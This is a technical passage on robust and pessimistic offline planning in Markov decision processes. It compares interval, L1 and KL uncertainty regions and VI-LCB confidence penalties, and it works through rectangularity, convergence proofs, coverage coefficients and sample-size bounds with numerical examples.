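Over many steps, the worst case can fall far below the estimate. In Lobel and Parr's two-state example, one state gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives 0 forever. If the process stayed in the rewarding state in all 200 recorded trials, and u is the upper limit on the probability of moving to the other state, the robust equation is V = 1 + γ(1 − u)V, so V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − u)). With γ = 0.99, the estimated value is 100. At the error level used for A and B, the Clopper-Pearson limit of 0.024 gives a pessimistic value of about 30, and Hoeffding's limit of 0.109 gives about 8.5. The choice of interval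 changes the bound by a factor of 3.5 here, though it mattered little for B's five trials.

### The inner minimisation for intervals

When intervals bound the transition probabilities, the inner minimum has a simple solution. *IntervalMDP.jl* (Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2024), which presents a software package for interval MDPs, gives this solution in a few lines of code, following the method of Givan and colleagues.

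1. Give every successor its lower limit.
2. Compute the spare probability, which is 1 minus the sum of the lower limits.
3. Go through the successors from the lowest value to the highest. Raise each one to its upper limit, or by whatever spare probability is left if that is less.

No other permitted distribution has a lower expected value. In any other one, some probability could be moved from one successor to a lower-valued one without breaking a limit, and the move would not raise the expected value. The procedure needs lower limits that sum to at most 1 and upper limits that sum to at least 1. Intervals that contain the observed frequencies meet this condition because the frequencies sum to 1.

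The table applies the procedure to A and B with the Hoeffding intervals. The spare probability is 0.328 for A and 0.892 for B.

| Successor | A: lower limit | A: added | A: worst case | B: lower limit | B: added | B: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (worth 0) | 0.091 | 0.219 | 0.309 | 0 | 0.692 | 0.692 |
| Partial success (worth 0.5) | 0.091 | 0.109 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
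| Success (worth 1) | 0.491 | 0 | 0.491 | 0.108 | 0 | 0.108 |

A's pessimistic value is 0.491 + 0.5 × 0.200 = 0.591, and B's is 0.108 + 0.5 × 0.200 = 0.208, so the pessimistic planner chooses A. Under plain planning, B had the higher value, 0.9 to A's 0.7. With Clopper-Pearson intervals, the pessimistic values are about 0.62 for A and 0.30 for B, so the planner still chooses A.

The reversal means only that the data guarantee a higher value for A, not that A is better. If B's outcomes kept occurring with the same frequencies, its pessimistic value would equal A's after about 25 trials.

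In a model with several steps, the order of the successors can change as their values change, so the planner has to sort them again in each round. For a state-action pair with no trials, the planner puts all the probability on the successor with the lowest value. If it has no list of possible successors, it uses the worst state in the whole model, however far away that state is.

### The same step for other regions

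For an L1 ball, Iyengar showed that the worst distribution comes from moving probability from the best successors to the worst one. The total moved is half the radius, because every unit moved counts twice in the L1 distance, once where it leaves and once where it arrives. If the best successor has enough probability to supply the whole amount, the minimum is

Σ p̂(s') · V(s') − (radius/2) · (highest V − lowest V)

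If it does not, the next best successor supplies the rest.

Half of Weissman's radius is 0.109 for A and 0.692 for B. The successors' values range from 0 to 1, so the pessimistic values are 0.7 − 0.109 = 0.591 for A and 0.9 − 0.692 = 0.208 for B. These match the interval results because the two regions are identical when there are three successors.

With more successors, the L1 ball and the Clopper-Pearson intervals can give very different results. For the earlier action with 50 equally frequent successors, half worth 1 and half worth 0, the pessimistic value is 0.19 with the L1 ball and 0.05 with the intervals. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, a shorter version of their work, warn that interval models can represent statistical uncertainty very poorly and lead to very cautious policies.

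Both research groups favoured regions based on Kullback-Leibler divergence, for which the planner can solve the inner minimisation by bisection on a single number. The order of the two distributions in the divergence turns out to matter a great deal when data are scarce. Iyengar's region contains every p with

Σ p(s') · ln(p(s')/p̂(s')) ≤ t

where t comes from a chi-squared approximation and shrinks in proportion to the number of trials. The worst distribution multiplies each observed frequency by a factor that falls as the successor's value rises, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. A successor with an observed frequency of zero therefore keeps a probability of zero. This region cannot represent the possibility that B fails.

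With the example's budget of 0.05 per pair, Iyengar's region gives pessimistic values of 0.629 for A and 0.646 for B, so a planner using it still picks B. The likelihood region of Nilim and El Ghaoui reverses p̂ and p, as Filippi and colleagues do. Unlike Iyengar's region, it sensibly allows for successors that have not yet been observed. With the same t, it gives 0.628 for A and 0.478 for B, so the planner picks A. Neither result carries a guarantee here, because the chi-squared approximation requires large samples and B has only five trials.

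### What the computation costs

An ordinary Bellman update for one state-action pair with n successors takes about n multiplications. Sorting the successors raises the work to the order of n log n operations for both intervals and L1 balls. If rewards do not depend on the successor, the planner can sort all the states once per round and use the same order for every pair. Nilim and El Ghaoui found a similar logarithmic factor for their regions and concluded that robustness requires practically no extra computation.

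Measured times are worse, but still manageable. Iyengar generated random problems with ten actions and a discount factor of 0.9, using a region that approximates the relative-entropy one. Ordinary and robust value iteration both took about 150 rounds. With 500 states, the robust version took about 9 seconds and the ordinary version about 5. With 2,000 states, they took 650 and 136 seconds. Iyengar called these experiments preliminary and noted that the code needed optimising.

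The method used for the inner step matters much more. In an inventory problem with 200 states and 200 actions, Petrik timed an ordinary Bellman update at 0.04 seconds. A robust update with L1 balls took 1.1 minutes when a general-purpose solver solved each inner minimisation as a linear program. The specialised algorithm in *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2018) computed the same update exactly in 0.6 seconds.

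Mathiesen and colleagues compared three programs on 35 models with interval transition probabilities, the largest with tens of millions of transitions. Each program computed the best pessimistic probability of reaching a goal within 200 steps. On the largest model, PRISM took 1,235 seconds. IntervalMDP.jl took 372 seconds on an ordinary processor and 30 seconds on a graphics card, which can update many states in parallel because the updates do not depend on one another.

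Some standard methods for solving ordinary MDPs do not carry over to robust ones. A linear program can solve an ordinary MDP, but Iyengar found that the natural robust counterpart is not a convex problem. Petrik warns that a naive version of policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, can cycle forever. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) shows that deciding whether the robust value exceeds a given threshold is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly but not necessarily find quickly. For ordinary MDPs, linear programming answers the same question in polynomial time. Robust value iteration remains practical because a planner with a fixed discount factor needs only an approximate answer.

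### Rectangularity and bad luck everywhere at once

Regions that give each state-action pair its own intervals or its own ball are automatically rectangular, and dynamic programming depends on this property. The planner finds the worst case from the next state onwards, then the worst distribution for the current step, and combines them. This gives the true worst case only if any distribution allowed at the current step can occur with any distribution allowed later. If a bad distribution at one pair ruled out a bad distribution at another, the combination would describe a model outside the region.

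A two-state example shows the effect. A ferry needs an east wind to reach an island and any other wind to return. The probability p of an east wind is the same on each trip; it is unknown, but based on the data it lies between 0.3 and 0.7. A completed round trip is worth 1 and a failed one is worth 0, so the expected value is p(1 − p).

- With one p for both legs, the lowest value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.
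- With a separate choice for each leg, nature sets p to 0.3 on the way out and 0.7 on the way back. The lowest value is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

If the ferry operator could earn a guaranteed 0.15 by staying in port, the rectangular calculation would rank staying above the trip, although the trip is worth at least 0.21 in every possible model. Iyengar gives a similar case in which an observer draws a ball from an urn and learns its colour in two stages. The unknown contents of the urn determine the probabilities at both stages, but rectangularity treats the stages as if they involved two unrelated urns.

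Rectangular regions are too cautious even when pairs, unlike the ferry's legs, share no parameter. Suppose a policy needs two different actions to succeed in turn, and each succeeded in 120 of 200 trials. The estimated chance that both succeed is 0.36. With Hoeffding's lower limit of 0.491 for each action, the pessimistic value is 0.24. If an action's true success probability were 0.491, the chance of seeing 120 or more successes would be about one in 800. With independent trials, the chance of seeing this for both actions would be less than one in 500,000. The calculation still uses the lower limit for both, and a longer chain adds more such coincidences.

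The equation seems to let nature pick a new distribution on every visit to a pair, although the real probabilities are fixed. Under rectangularity, this extra freedom does not make the plan more pessimistic. Iyengar proved that a stationary policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state, has the same worst-case discounted value whether the distributions are fixed or can change, because a distribution that is worst on one visit to a pair is also worst on every later visit.

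Iyengar adds that a planner facing fixed probabilities should not use a stationary policy, presumably because it could learn from experience. Learning can improve results in most models of the region, but it cannot raise the guarantee. In the model made up of the worst distributions at the solution of the robust equation, the robust values solve the ordinary Bellman equation, so no policy can do better, with or without learning. Nilim and El Ghaoui prove the same equality for discounted problems. They also show that with a finite horizon, where the two versions can differ, the gap shrinks by a factor of γ with each added step.

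### Regions that are not fully rectangular

A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, lets the transition distributions for different actions in the same state depend on each other but keeps different states independent. The worst case for each state is then fixed before the action is drawn, so the planner can gain by choosing actions at random.

Petrik illustrates this with a simulated crop pest. The state is a pest population between 0 and 50, and the actions are four pesticides and no treatment. The best policy for the estimated model earns $8,820 in that model. If the transition distribution for each state-action pair can be off by an L1 distance of 0.05, that policy loses $7,961 in the worst case. The policy with the best worst-case return loses $27. If the 0.05 is instead a total for each state, shared among the five actions, a randomised policy guarantees $3,942.

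Randomising helps because nature has to divide its total among all the actions the planner might take. If the policy fixes one action per state, nature can use the whole total on that action, so the guarantee stays at −$27. But part of the improvement comes from the smaller region, and counts that justify a radius of 0.05 for each action do not justify a total of 0.05 for all five. A planner who enlarged the total to keep the same confidence level would gain less.

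Regions that also link different states are harder to use. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) derive a confidence region from an observed history and look for the policy with the best worst case. Petrik reports that they also proved the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time, and most experts believe none exists. Even computing the pessimistic value of one given policy is NP-hard.

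In *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) asked whether any region could avoid this difficulty. Researchers had proposed many kinds, each with its own proofs. The paper shows that, without assumptions about the rewards, only s-rectangular regions, which include fully rectangular ones, are tractable. In a 2025 talk on the same work, Grand-Clément and colleagues described many other regions as weakly tractable, so although the result rules out a general method, a planner may still be able to use linked states in particular problems.

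A planner can replace a linked region with a larger rectangular one. This is safe because the larger region contains the true model whenever the original does, but the pessimistic value will either fall or stay the same. Value iteration makes this replacement implicitly. According to *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023), running value iteration on a linked region gives the value for the smallest s-rectangular region containing it, and the resulting policy is too cautious. In the ferry example, the replacement lowers the pessimistic value from 0.21 to 0.09. Schnitzer and colleagues use such replacements for models whose transitions share unknown parameters.

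### When an interval includes zero

Intervals cause a different problem when the aim is to reach a goal eventually, without discounting. Wu and Koutsoukos (2008) extended the interval methods of Givan and colleagues to this aim. If the lower limit for a transition is zero, the region includes models in which the transition never happens. When every path to the goal depends on such a transition, the worst-case probability of reaching the goal is zero.

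The choice of interval formula can change the guarantee from the worst possible to the best possible. Suppose the earlier action, which leads either to the goal or back to the same state, reached the goal once in five trials. At the error level used for A and B, Hoeffding's lower limit on the chance of reaching the goal in one trial is 0, so the pessimistic probability of ever reaching it is also 0. The Clopper-Pearson lower limit for the same trials is 0.0017, which is enough to raise the pessimistic probability to 1.

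The Clopper-Pearson lower limit is above zero as soon as a successor has appeared once, while Hoeffding's is above zero only when the observed frequency exceeds the half-width. That takes 60 trials for a successor that appears in a fifth of them, and about 6,000 for one that appears in 2%. This is a strong reason to avoid Hoeffding's intervals when a planner must reach a goal.

Changing the interval formula does not help when a necessary transition has never been observed, because every sound interval for its probability starts at zero. Many methods assume that the planner knows which successors are possible. As Schnitzer and colleagues explain, the planner can then replace a lower limit of zero with a small positive number ε, so that the worst-case model cannot assign the transition probability zero. The true model stays in the region only if the transition's true probability is at least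 ε.

In the example with one repeated action, any positive ε raises the pessimistic probability from 0 to 1. The guarantee then depends on the assumed list of successors and very little on the counts.

A very small ε also makes value iteration slow and can cause it to stop too early. With ε = 10⁻⁷, value iteration from zero adds at most 10⁻⁷ to the value in each round and takes about seven million rounds to reach 0.5. A program that stops when the values change by less than 10⁻⁶, the tolerance in a code example by Mathiesen and colleagues, would stop after one round and return a valid lower bound too close to zero to be useful.

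Discounting removes the jump between 0 and 1. If reaching the goal is worth 1 and γ is 0.99, a lower limit of 0.0017 gives a pessimistic value of about 0.14, and the value falls smoothly to 0 as the lower limit does. A deadline has the same effect, since a very unlikely transition will probably not happen within a fixed number of steps. Both change the question from whether the process ever reaches the goal to whether it gets there soon enough, which is often the more relevant question in planning.

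Schnitzer and colleagues note that robust value iteration can handle intervals that include zero when the aim is to reach a goal. The result may be low, but it is correct. More complicated requirements, such as visiting a place repeatedly while avoiding a hazard, can depend on which transitions exist. Intervals that include zero let nature change the model's structure as well as its probabilities, and methods for such requirements usually take the list of successors as given.

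## How does subtracting a penalty for thin data work?

Robust value iteration searches a region of models for the worst one. Since planning needs only the average value of the next state, a planner can instead estimate that average from the observed frequencies and subtract a penalty large enough to cover the likely error. The penalty is smaller for state-action pairs that have been tried more often.

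### Value iteration with lower confidence bounds

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) calls this method VI-LCB, short for value iteration with lower confidence bounds. Li and colleagues use a simpler version, in which the planner is given the rewards and uses all the data in every round.

1. Estimate the transition probabilities P̂ from the counts.
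2. Set every action value Q(s,a) to 0.
3. Let V(s') be the highest action value in each state s'.
4. Replace every action value with max{ r(s,a) + γ · Σ P̂(s'|s,a) · V(s') − b(s,a), 0 }, where b(s,a) is the penalty.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the values settle, then choose the action with the highest value in each state.

Truncating values at zero in step 4 is safe because rewards are never negative, so no true value is below zero. Without truncation, a huge penalty at one pair could push the values of earlier pairs below the worst possible outcome.

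Rashidinejad and colleagues base their penalty on Hoeffding's inequality:

b(s,a) = (1/(1 − γ)) · √(L / max(N(s,a), 1))

Here L is a constant times a logarithm that grows with the number of pairs, the number of rounds and 1/δ. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the largest value a state can have, so the penalty covers the case where next-state values span the whole possible range.

Li and colleagues use the observed spread instead. Let Var be the variance of V(s') under the estimated probabilities, N the total number of transitions in the data, and ℓ = ln(N/((1 − γ)δ)). Their penalty is

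b(s,a) = min{ max{ √(c·ℓ·Var / N(s,a)), 2c·ℓ / ((1 − γ)·N(s,a)) }, 1/(1 − γ) } + 5/N

where c is a constant, 144 in their proof. The variance term does most of the work when there are many trials. The term beside it guards against a small sample that happens to show too little variance, and the cap of 1/(1 − γ) reflects the fact that no error can be larger. The final 5/N covers the small error left when the planner stops after finitely many rounds.

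The penalty for a state-action pair with no trials equals the cap, so the pair's value is 0. This is harsher than using the worst model in a region, under which the agent still receives the known reward r(s,a) and then moves to the lowest-valued state.

Penalties can also be subtracted without estimating a model. In *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2022) subtract them in Q-learning, which adjusts action values one recorded transition at a time and never stores transition probabilities. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) report that planning with an estimated model can make the best possible use of the data, up to constants and logarithms. They say it is an open question whether methods without a model can always match this while still using less memory.

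### Why the updates still converge

A Hoeffding-style penalty depends only on the counts, so the planner subtracts the same amount whatever the current values are. Truncating at zero cannot increase the difference between two sets of values. Each round therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as in ordinary value iteration.

The variance-based penalty is harder to use because it depends on the successors' values. Suppose one successor appeared once in 100 trials and has value x > 0, while all the others have value 0. The mean is 0.01x and the standard deviation is about 0.1x. If the planner subtracts 0.2 standard deviations, the result is about −0.01x before discounting. Raising the successor's value therefore lowers the bound, and updates that behave this way may not converge.

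The inner maximum in Li and colleagues' formula prevents this. If σ is the standard deviation of the next value and κ is √(c·ℓ/N(s,a)), the variance term is κσ.

1. The variance term applies only when κσ is at least 2κ²/(1 − γ), which means that κ/σ is at most (1 − γ)/2.
2. Raising V(s') by a small amount h raises the discounted mean by γ · P̂(s'|s,a) · h.
3. It raises the penalty by P̂(s'|s,a) · h · κ(V(s') − mean)/σ. No value is more than 1/(1 − γ) above the mean, so this is at most half of P̂(s'|s,a) · h.
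4. If γ is at least 1/2, the bound therefore never falls when a value rises.
5. Adding any amount d to every value leaves the variance unchanged and raises the discounted mean by γd.

Steps 4 and 5 imply that if two guesses at the action values differ by at most d, the results after one round differ by at most γd. Li and colleagues proved this contraction for γ of at least 1/2. Repeated rounds therefore bring the values toward a unique solution, from below if the planner starts from zero. With 10,000 transitions and γ = 0.9, 110 rounds bring every action value within 1/10,000 of the solution.

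Two recent papers extend the argument. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) proves a similar contraction for a risk-averse planner. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) obtains a unique solution when policies are penalized for departing from a given reference policy.

### What the penalties guarantee

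Let Q̂ and V̂ be the action and state values at the solution, and let π̂ be the resulting policy. The guarantee rests on one condition, that each penalty is at least as large as the error in its pair's average:

γ · |Σ (P̂(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a)) · V̂(s')| ≤ b(s,a) for every pair

If the condition holds, V̂ never exceeds the true value of π̂.

1. If Q̂(s,a) is positive, it equals r(s,a) + γ · Σ P̂(s'|s,a) · V̂(s') − b(s,a). The penalty covers the error, so this is at most r(s,a) + γ · Σ P(s'|s,a) · V̂(s'), which uses the true probabilities.
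2. If Q̂(s,a) is 0, the same inequality holds because rewards and values are never negative.
3. The true value of π̂ satisfies the corresponding equation exactly: it equals the reward plus γ times the average true value of the next state.
4. Let D be the largest amount by which V̂ exceeds the true value of π̂ in any state. Subtracting the equation in step 3 from the inequality for the action π̂ takes gives D ≤ γD. Since γ is below 1, D cannot be positive.

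A similar comparison gives the loss against the optimal policy π*. Let V* be the optimal value and a* the action π* takes in state s.

1. The planner chose the highest action value, so V̂(s) is at least Q̂(s,a*).
2. Q̂(s,a*) is at least r(s,a*) + γ · Σ P̂(s'|s,a*) · V̂(s') − b(s,a*).
3. Replacing P̂ with P can lower this by at most another b(s,a*), so V̂(s) is at least r(s,a*) + γ · Σ P(s'|s,a*) · V̂(s') − 2b(s,a*).
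4. V*(s) equals r(s,a*) + γ · Σ P(s'|s,a*) · V*(s'). The gap V*(s) − V̂(s) is therefore at most 2b(s,a*) plus γ times the average gap in the next state.
5. Applying step 4 to the next state, the one after it, and so on adds up the penalties along the path.

Since V̂ is at most the true value of π̂, the loss satisfies

V*(s) − V^π̂(s) ≤ 2 · Σ γ^t · E[b(s_t, a_t)]

where V^π̂ is the true value of π̂, the sum runs over steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the expectation is over the states and actions that π* would meet in the true model. The factor of 2 arises because the planner subtracts the penalty from an estimate that may already be too low by the same amount. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proved the result for problems with a fixed number of steps, and *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the discounted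 form.

Penalties at state-action pairs that π* never visits do not appear in the bound, so they can be arbitrarily large without loosening it. They must still be valid, because otherwise an estimate that is too high by chance could lead the planner to choose a worse policy. Buckman and colleagues' bound for plain planning includes the largest overestimate among all policies, so errors at pairs that π* never visits can loosen it.

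Jin and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the loss into three terms. They define the error at a pair as the reward plus the true average of V̂ at the next state, minus the computed action value. The loss equals the expected sum of these errors along the optimal policy's path, minus the expected sum along the chosen policy's path, plus a term that is never positive when the planner picks the highest action value. Under plain planning, the chosen policy tends to pass through pairs with overestimated values, because the same data produced both the policy and the errors. The errors at those pairs are negative, so subtracting them increases the loss. Valid penalties make every error zero or positive, so subtracting the sum along the chosen policy's path cannot increase the loss.

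The proof never uses the optimality of π*, so the planner also does nearly as well as any other policy whose path has small penalties. Rashidinejad and colleagues state their version for an arbitrary comparison policy. The broader guarantee matters when the data hardly cover the optimal policy's path, as measured by the coverage coefficient, but cover a reasonable alternative well.

### One average instead of three probabilities

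In the example, the planner knows what each outcome is worth, so each action requires only one average. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of any quantity between 0 and 1. With a budget of 0.05 per action, an action's estimated value is too high by more than

√(ln(1/0.05) / (2n))

with probability at most 0.05. This gives a penalty of 0.087 for A and 0.547 for B.

| Method | Lower bound for A | Lower bound for B |
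|---|---|---|
| Worst model, Hoeffding intervals or L1 ball | 0.591 | 0.208 |
| Worst model, Clopper-Pearson intervals | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Hoeffding penalty | 0.613 | 0.353 |
| Empirical Bernstein penalty | 0.580 | 0 |

The planner still chooses A, but the bound for B is much higher than any worst-model bound in the table. The L1 ball must hold for six groups of successors, so its logarithm contains 120 where the penalty's contains 20. For A, the Clopper-Pearson intervals give a slightly better bound than the Hoeffding penalty because they adapt to the observed frequencies. If the frequencies of B's outcomes stayed the same, its bound would overtake A's after 19 trials, compared with about 25 for the worst model with Hoeffding intervals.

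A lower bound only has to allow for estimates that are too high. The loss guarantee also has to allow for estimates that are too low, which puts 40 inside the logarithm and raises the penalties to 0.096 and 0.607. If A is the better action, the planner loses at most 2 × 0.096, or about 0.19. Adding a hundred more actions like B would increase this figure only because the error budget would be divided among more actions.

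If B is the better action, the bound on the loss is 1.21, which guarantees nothing because no action is worth more than 1. The planner is still guaranteed to do no more than 0.19 worse than A. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the penalty generally makes the policy avoid actions with little data, even if their true value might be high.

### When the observed variance helps

A's outcomes have a variance of 0.16, below the maximum of 0.25 for values between 0 and 1, but Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound still gives A a larger penalty than Hoeffding's, about 0.12 compared with 0.087. Of that 0.12, the variance term contributes 0.077 and the correction for not knowing the true variance contributes 0.043. For B, the correction alone is 2.15, which pushes the lower bound below zero, so it is truncated to zero.

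The correction matters less as data accumulate, so the variance-based penalty eventually becomes smaller than Hoeffding's if the variance is small enough. This takes about 3,900 trials at A's variance, about 84 at a variance of 0.01, and 52 even if every trial leads to the same value. Above a variance of about 0.20, Hoeffding's penalty is smaller for every number of trials.

Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, call a penalty based only on the horizon and the count crude, because it gives no credit for predictable transitions. For a problem with H steps, they use

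2√(Var·ι / n) + 14H·ι / n

where Var is the estimated variance of the reward plus the next value, n is the number of trials of the pair at that step, and ι is the logarithm of HSA/δ, with S states and A actions.

Using the variance helps most over long horizons. With γ = 0.99, values can range from 0 to 100, and Hoeffding's inequality allows for a standard deviation of 50 at every step, which no policy can have. The total discounted reward also lies between 0 and 100, so its variance is at most 2,500. If the rewards are known, that variance is the sum over steps of γ^(2(t+1)) times the expected variance of the next state's value. The weights add up to about 49, so the weighted average variance per step is at most about 51, a standard deviation of about 7. According to Li and colleagues, the variance-based penalty reduces the number of samples their theorem requires by a factor of 1/(1 − γ).

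The researchers tested the penalty on a gambler who bets whole dollars on a coin that lands heads 45% of the time and tries to reach 50 dollars within 100 bets. With a sample size of 50, VI-LCB had a smaller loss than plain value iteration from every starting balance, averaged over ten runs. It also did better at every sample size from 54 to 22,026, and its loss fell almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. The researchers set the constant in the penalty to 0.05 instead of the 16 in their proof for problems with a fixed number of steps, so the penalties they tested carried no guarantee. They also drew samples across all the pairs and steps rather than from a behaviour policy that favoured some bets, so the test gives little evidence about how the penalty performs when counts are strongly uneven.

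### Values computed from the same data

Hoeffding's inequality for an average assumes that the planner fixed the values before seeing the outcomes. This is true in the one-step example, but it can fail in a longer problem, because the planner computes V̂ from the same counts that determine P̂. If the process can return to state s, the outcomes of actions in s affect the value of s, and this in turn affects the values of its successors. The planner then averages those successor values using the same outcomes.

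In the worst case, choosing values after seeing the counts could make the error large. For an action with 50 equally likely successors and 200 trials, the error limit was 0.096 for values fixed in advance. Assigning 1 to every successor that appeared more often than expected and 0 to the others would give an average error of about 0.19. Value iteration does not choose values this way, so its values probably depend much less on the counts, but a proof has to rule out the worst case.

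Rashidinejad and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting the data at random into T + 1 parts, where T is ln(N)/(1 − γ), and estimating the probabilities in each round from a part that earlier rounds have not used. The values from the previous round are then independent of the new frequencies. Because a part may be unrepresentative, the algorithm keeps a state's old value and action unless the new value is higher. The highest value so far is still a valid lower bound.

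With 10,000 transitions and γ = 0.9, the planner splits the data into about 93 parts. An action with 200 trials has about two in each part, so its penalty grows nearly tenfold even before the planner divides the error budget among the rounds. Rashidinejad and colleagues say the splitting is not needed in practice and only helps the analysis.

### Converting a region into a penalty

A planner can also derive the penalty from any confidence region, which gives a bound that holds for all value functions at once. The penalty is γ times the difference between the average next value under the observed frequencies and the lowest average the region allows. With this penalty, VI-LCB and robust value iteration use the same update. The truncation then has no effect, because rewards and values are never negative.

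For an L1 ball of radius ε, Iyengar's worst-case formula turns into the penalty

b(s,a) = γ · (ε/2) · (highest V − lowest V)

This covers the error for every V, including a V̂ computed from the same data. Subtracting the penalty is slightly more cautious than robust value iteration when the best successor has an observed probability below ε/2.

In the example, subtracting the penalty gives the worst-model bounds in the table. Rashidinejad and colleagues say that making the penalty cover every value function would increase it by a factor of √S, where S is the number of states. They avoid this factor by splitting the sample.

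A valid penalty can also be converted into a confidence set, but a weaker one. The set consists of all distributions whose average of V̂ is at least the estimated average minus b(s,a)/γ. It contains the true distribution but constrains only the average of V̂. If the rewards changed, a planner computing new values could reuse an L1 ball but would need a new argument that the penalty is valid.

### Leaving out one state at a time

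Li and colleagues reuse all the data in every round and still avoid the factor of √S. Their proof extends the technique Agarwal and colleagues used for equal sampling.

1. For a given state s, they construct an auxiliary problem in which the process never leaves s and collects a fixed reward there at each step.
2. The other states depend on s only through its value. If the fixed reward gives s the same value as in the real calculation, all the other states also keep the values from the real calculation.
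3. The right fixed reward depends on the data from s, so the proof covers a fine grid of possible rewards.
4. For each reward on the grid, the values in the auxiliary problem are independent of the outcomes observed at s, so an ordinary concentration inequality applies.
5. A union bound over the grid makes all these inequalities hold together, and one grid point gives values extremely close to V̂.

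The data from s now matter only through a single number, so covering all its possible values adds only a logarithmic term. The auxiliary problems are used only in the proof, so the planner never has to solve them.

The table compares the approaches for a state-action pair with 200 trials, next-state values between 0 and 1, and an error budget of 0.05. Each entry is calculated with Hoeffding's inequality and shows how far the estimated average could be from the true one. The approach that uses fresh samples has 93 rounds, and the one that leaves out one state uses a grid of 10,000 points.

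| Approach | 3 successors | 50 successors | 1,000 successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values fixed in advance | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Fresh samples in each round | over 1 | over 1 | over 1 |
| L1 ball | 0.109 | 0.307 | over 1 |
| Leaving out one state | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 |

With these settings, the L1 ball gives a smaller penalty than leaving out one state when a state-action pair has up to 14 successors. Leaving out one state is better for pairs with more successors, so it suits theorems about models with many states. Using fresh samples is useless at this sample size.

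The leave-one-out proof also requires independent transitions. The L1 penalty requires only a ball that contains the true distribution, so it works for trajectories too if the radius is valid for all sample sizes simultaneously.

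## What can be guaranteed when some states and actions were rarely tried?

The loss bound for planning with penalties adds up the penalties for the state-action pairs that the optimal policy would visit. These penalties are small only if those pairs appear often enough in the data. Theorists measure this with one number, the coverage coefficient C*.

Let d*(s,a) be the share of its discounted time that the optimal policy spends at a pair:

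d*(s,a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^t · P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

Let d_b(s,a) be the probability that a recorded transition starts from that pair. The coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

C* = max over (s,a) of d*(s,a) / d_b(s,a)

Both sets of shares add up to 1, so C* is at least 1. It equals 1 when the data match the optimal policy's visits.

In the example, the planner chooses once, so the optimal policy always takes the better action. If we take the observed shares as the probabilities, C* is 205/200 = 1.025 if A is optimal and 205/5 = 41 if B is. C* is unknown in practice because it depends on the unknown optimal policy. The penalty method doesn't require its value, but the guarantee is better when C* is small.

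The ratios multiply over several steps. Suppose the optimal policy must take an action as rare as B, then a second, equally rare action in a state that can be reached only through the first. The behaviour policy takes both about once in 41² = 1,681 attempts, and C*, measured step by step, is 1,681.

### From the loss bound to a sample size

The dependence on C* follows in four steps from the loss bound and the Hoeffding-style penalty. Let N be the total number of recorded transitions, S the number of states and L the logarithmic factor in the penalty.

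1. The discounted sum of penalties along the optimal path is Σ d*(s,a) · b(s,a) / (1 − γ), so the loss is at most twice this.
2. A pair has about N · d_b(s,a) trials, which is at least N · d*(s,a)/C*.
3. Its penalty is therefore at most √(L·C* / (N · d*(s,a))) / (1 − γ).
4. Multiplying by d*(s,a) and adding up leaves the sum of √d*(s,a). The optimal policy takes one action in each state, so at most S of these terms are above zero, and their sum is at most √S.

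Together these give

loss ≤ (2/(1 − γ)²) · √(L·S·C* / N)

Keeping the loss to at most ε therefore takes about 4·L·S·C*/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) transitions. This number is proportional to C*, so the planner needs 40 times as much data if B is the better action than if A is. This agrees with the earlier loss limits of 0.19 for A and 1.21 for B, which differ by a factor of √40.

Li and colleagues noticed that C* is stricter than it has to be for states that the optimal policy visits constantly. Suppose it spends 90% of its time in one of 20 states, and 5% of the data come from the right action there. The ratio is 18, although a twentieth of the data is a fair share for one state out of 20. Their clipped coefficient caps the numerator at 1/S:

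C*_clip = max over (s,a) of min{d*(s,a), 1/S} / d_b(s,a)

For that state the clipped ratio is 1. The derivation above still works with C*_clip in place of C*, except that √(2S) replaces √S in step 4, so clipping at most doubles the number of samples needed.

Clipping also connects this result to the one for equal sampling. If every state-action pair has an equal share of the data, C* can be as large as the number of pairs, but C*_clip is at most the number of actions. S · C*_clip is then at most the number of pairs, which is the factor in Agarwal and colleagues' total.

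### The best possible rate

Li and colleagues proved that value iteration with the variance-based penalty comes within ε of the best value, averaged over starting states, with probability at least 1 − 2δ if

N ≥ c · S · C*_clip · log(NS/((1 − γ)δ)) / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

for a certain constant c. The theorem covers γ of at least 1/2 and every ε up to 1/(1 − γ), the largest loss there can be. It also holds with C* instead of C*_clip.

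Earlier guarantees depended much more heavily on the horizon. The last column of the table gives the multiple of S·C* for γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Method | Samples needed | Multiple of S·C* |
|---|---|---|
| VI-LCB, Hoeffding penalty, fresh samples in each round | S·C*/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) | 10 billion |
| Pessimistic Q-learning, Hoeffding penalty | S·C*/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) | 10 billion |
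| Pessimistic Q-learning with variance reduction | S·C*/((1 − γ)³ε²) + S·C*/((1 − γ)⁴ε) | 101 million |
| VI-LCB, variance-based penalty, all data reused | S·C*/((1 − γ)³ε²) | 1 million |

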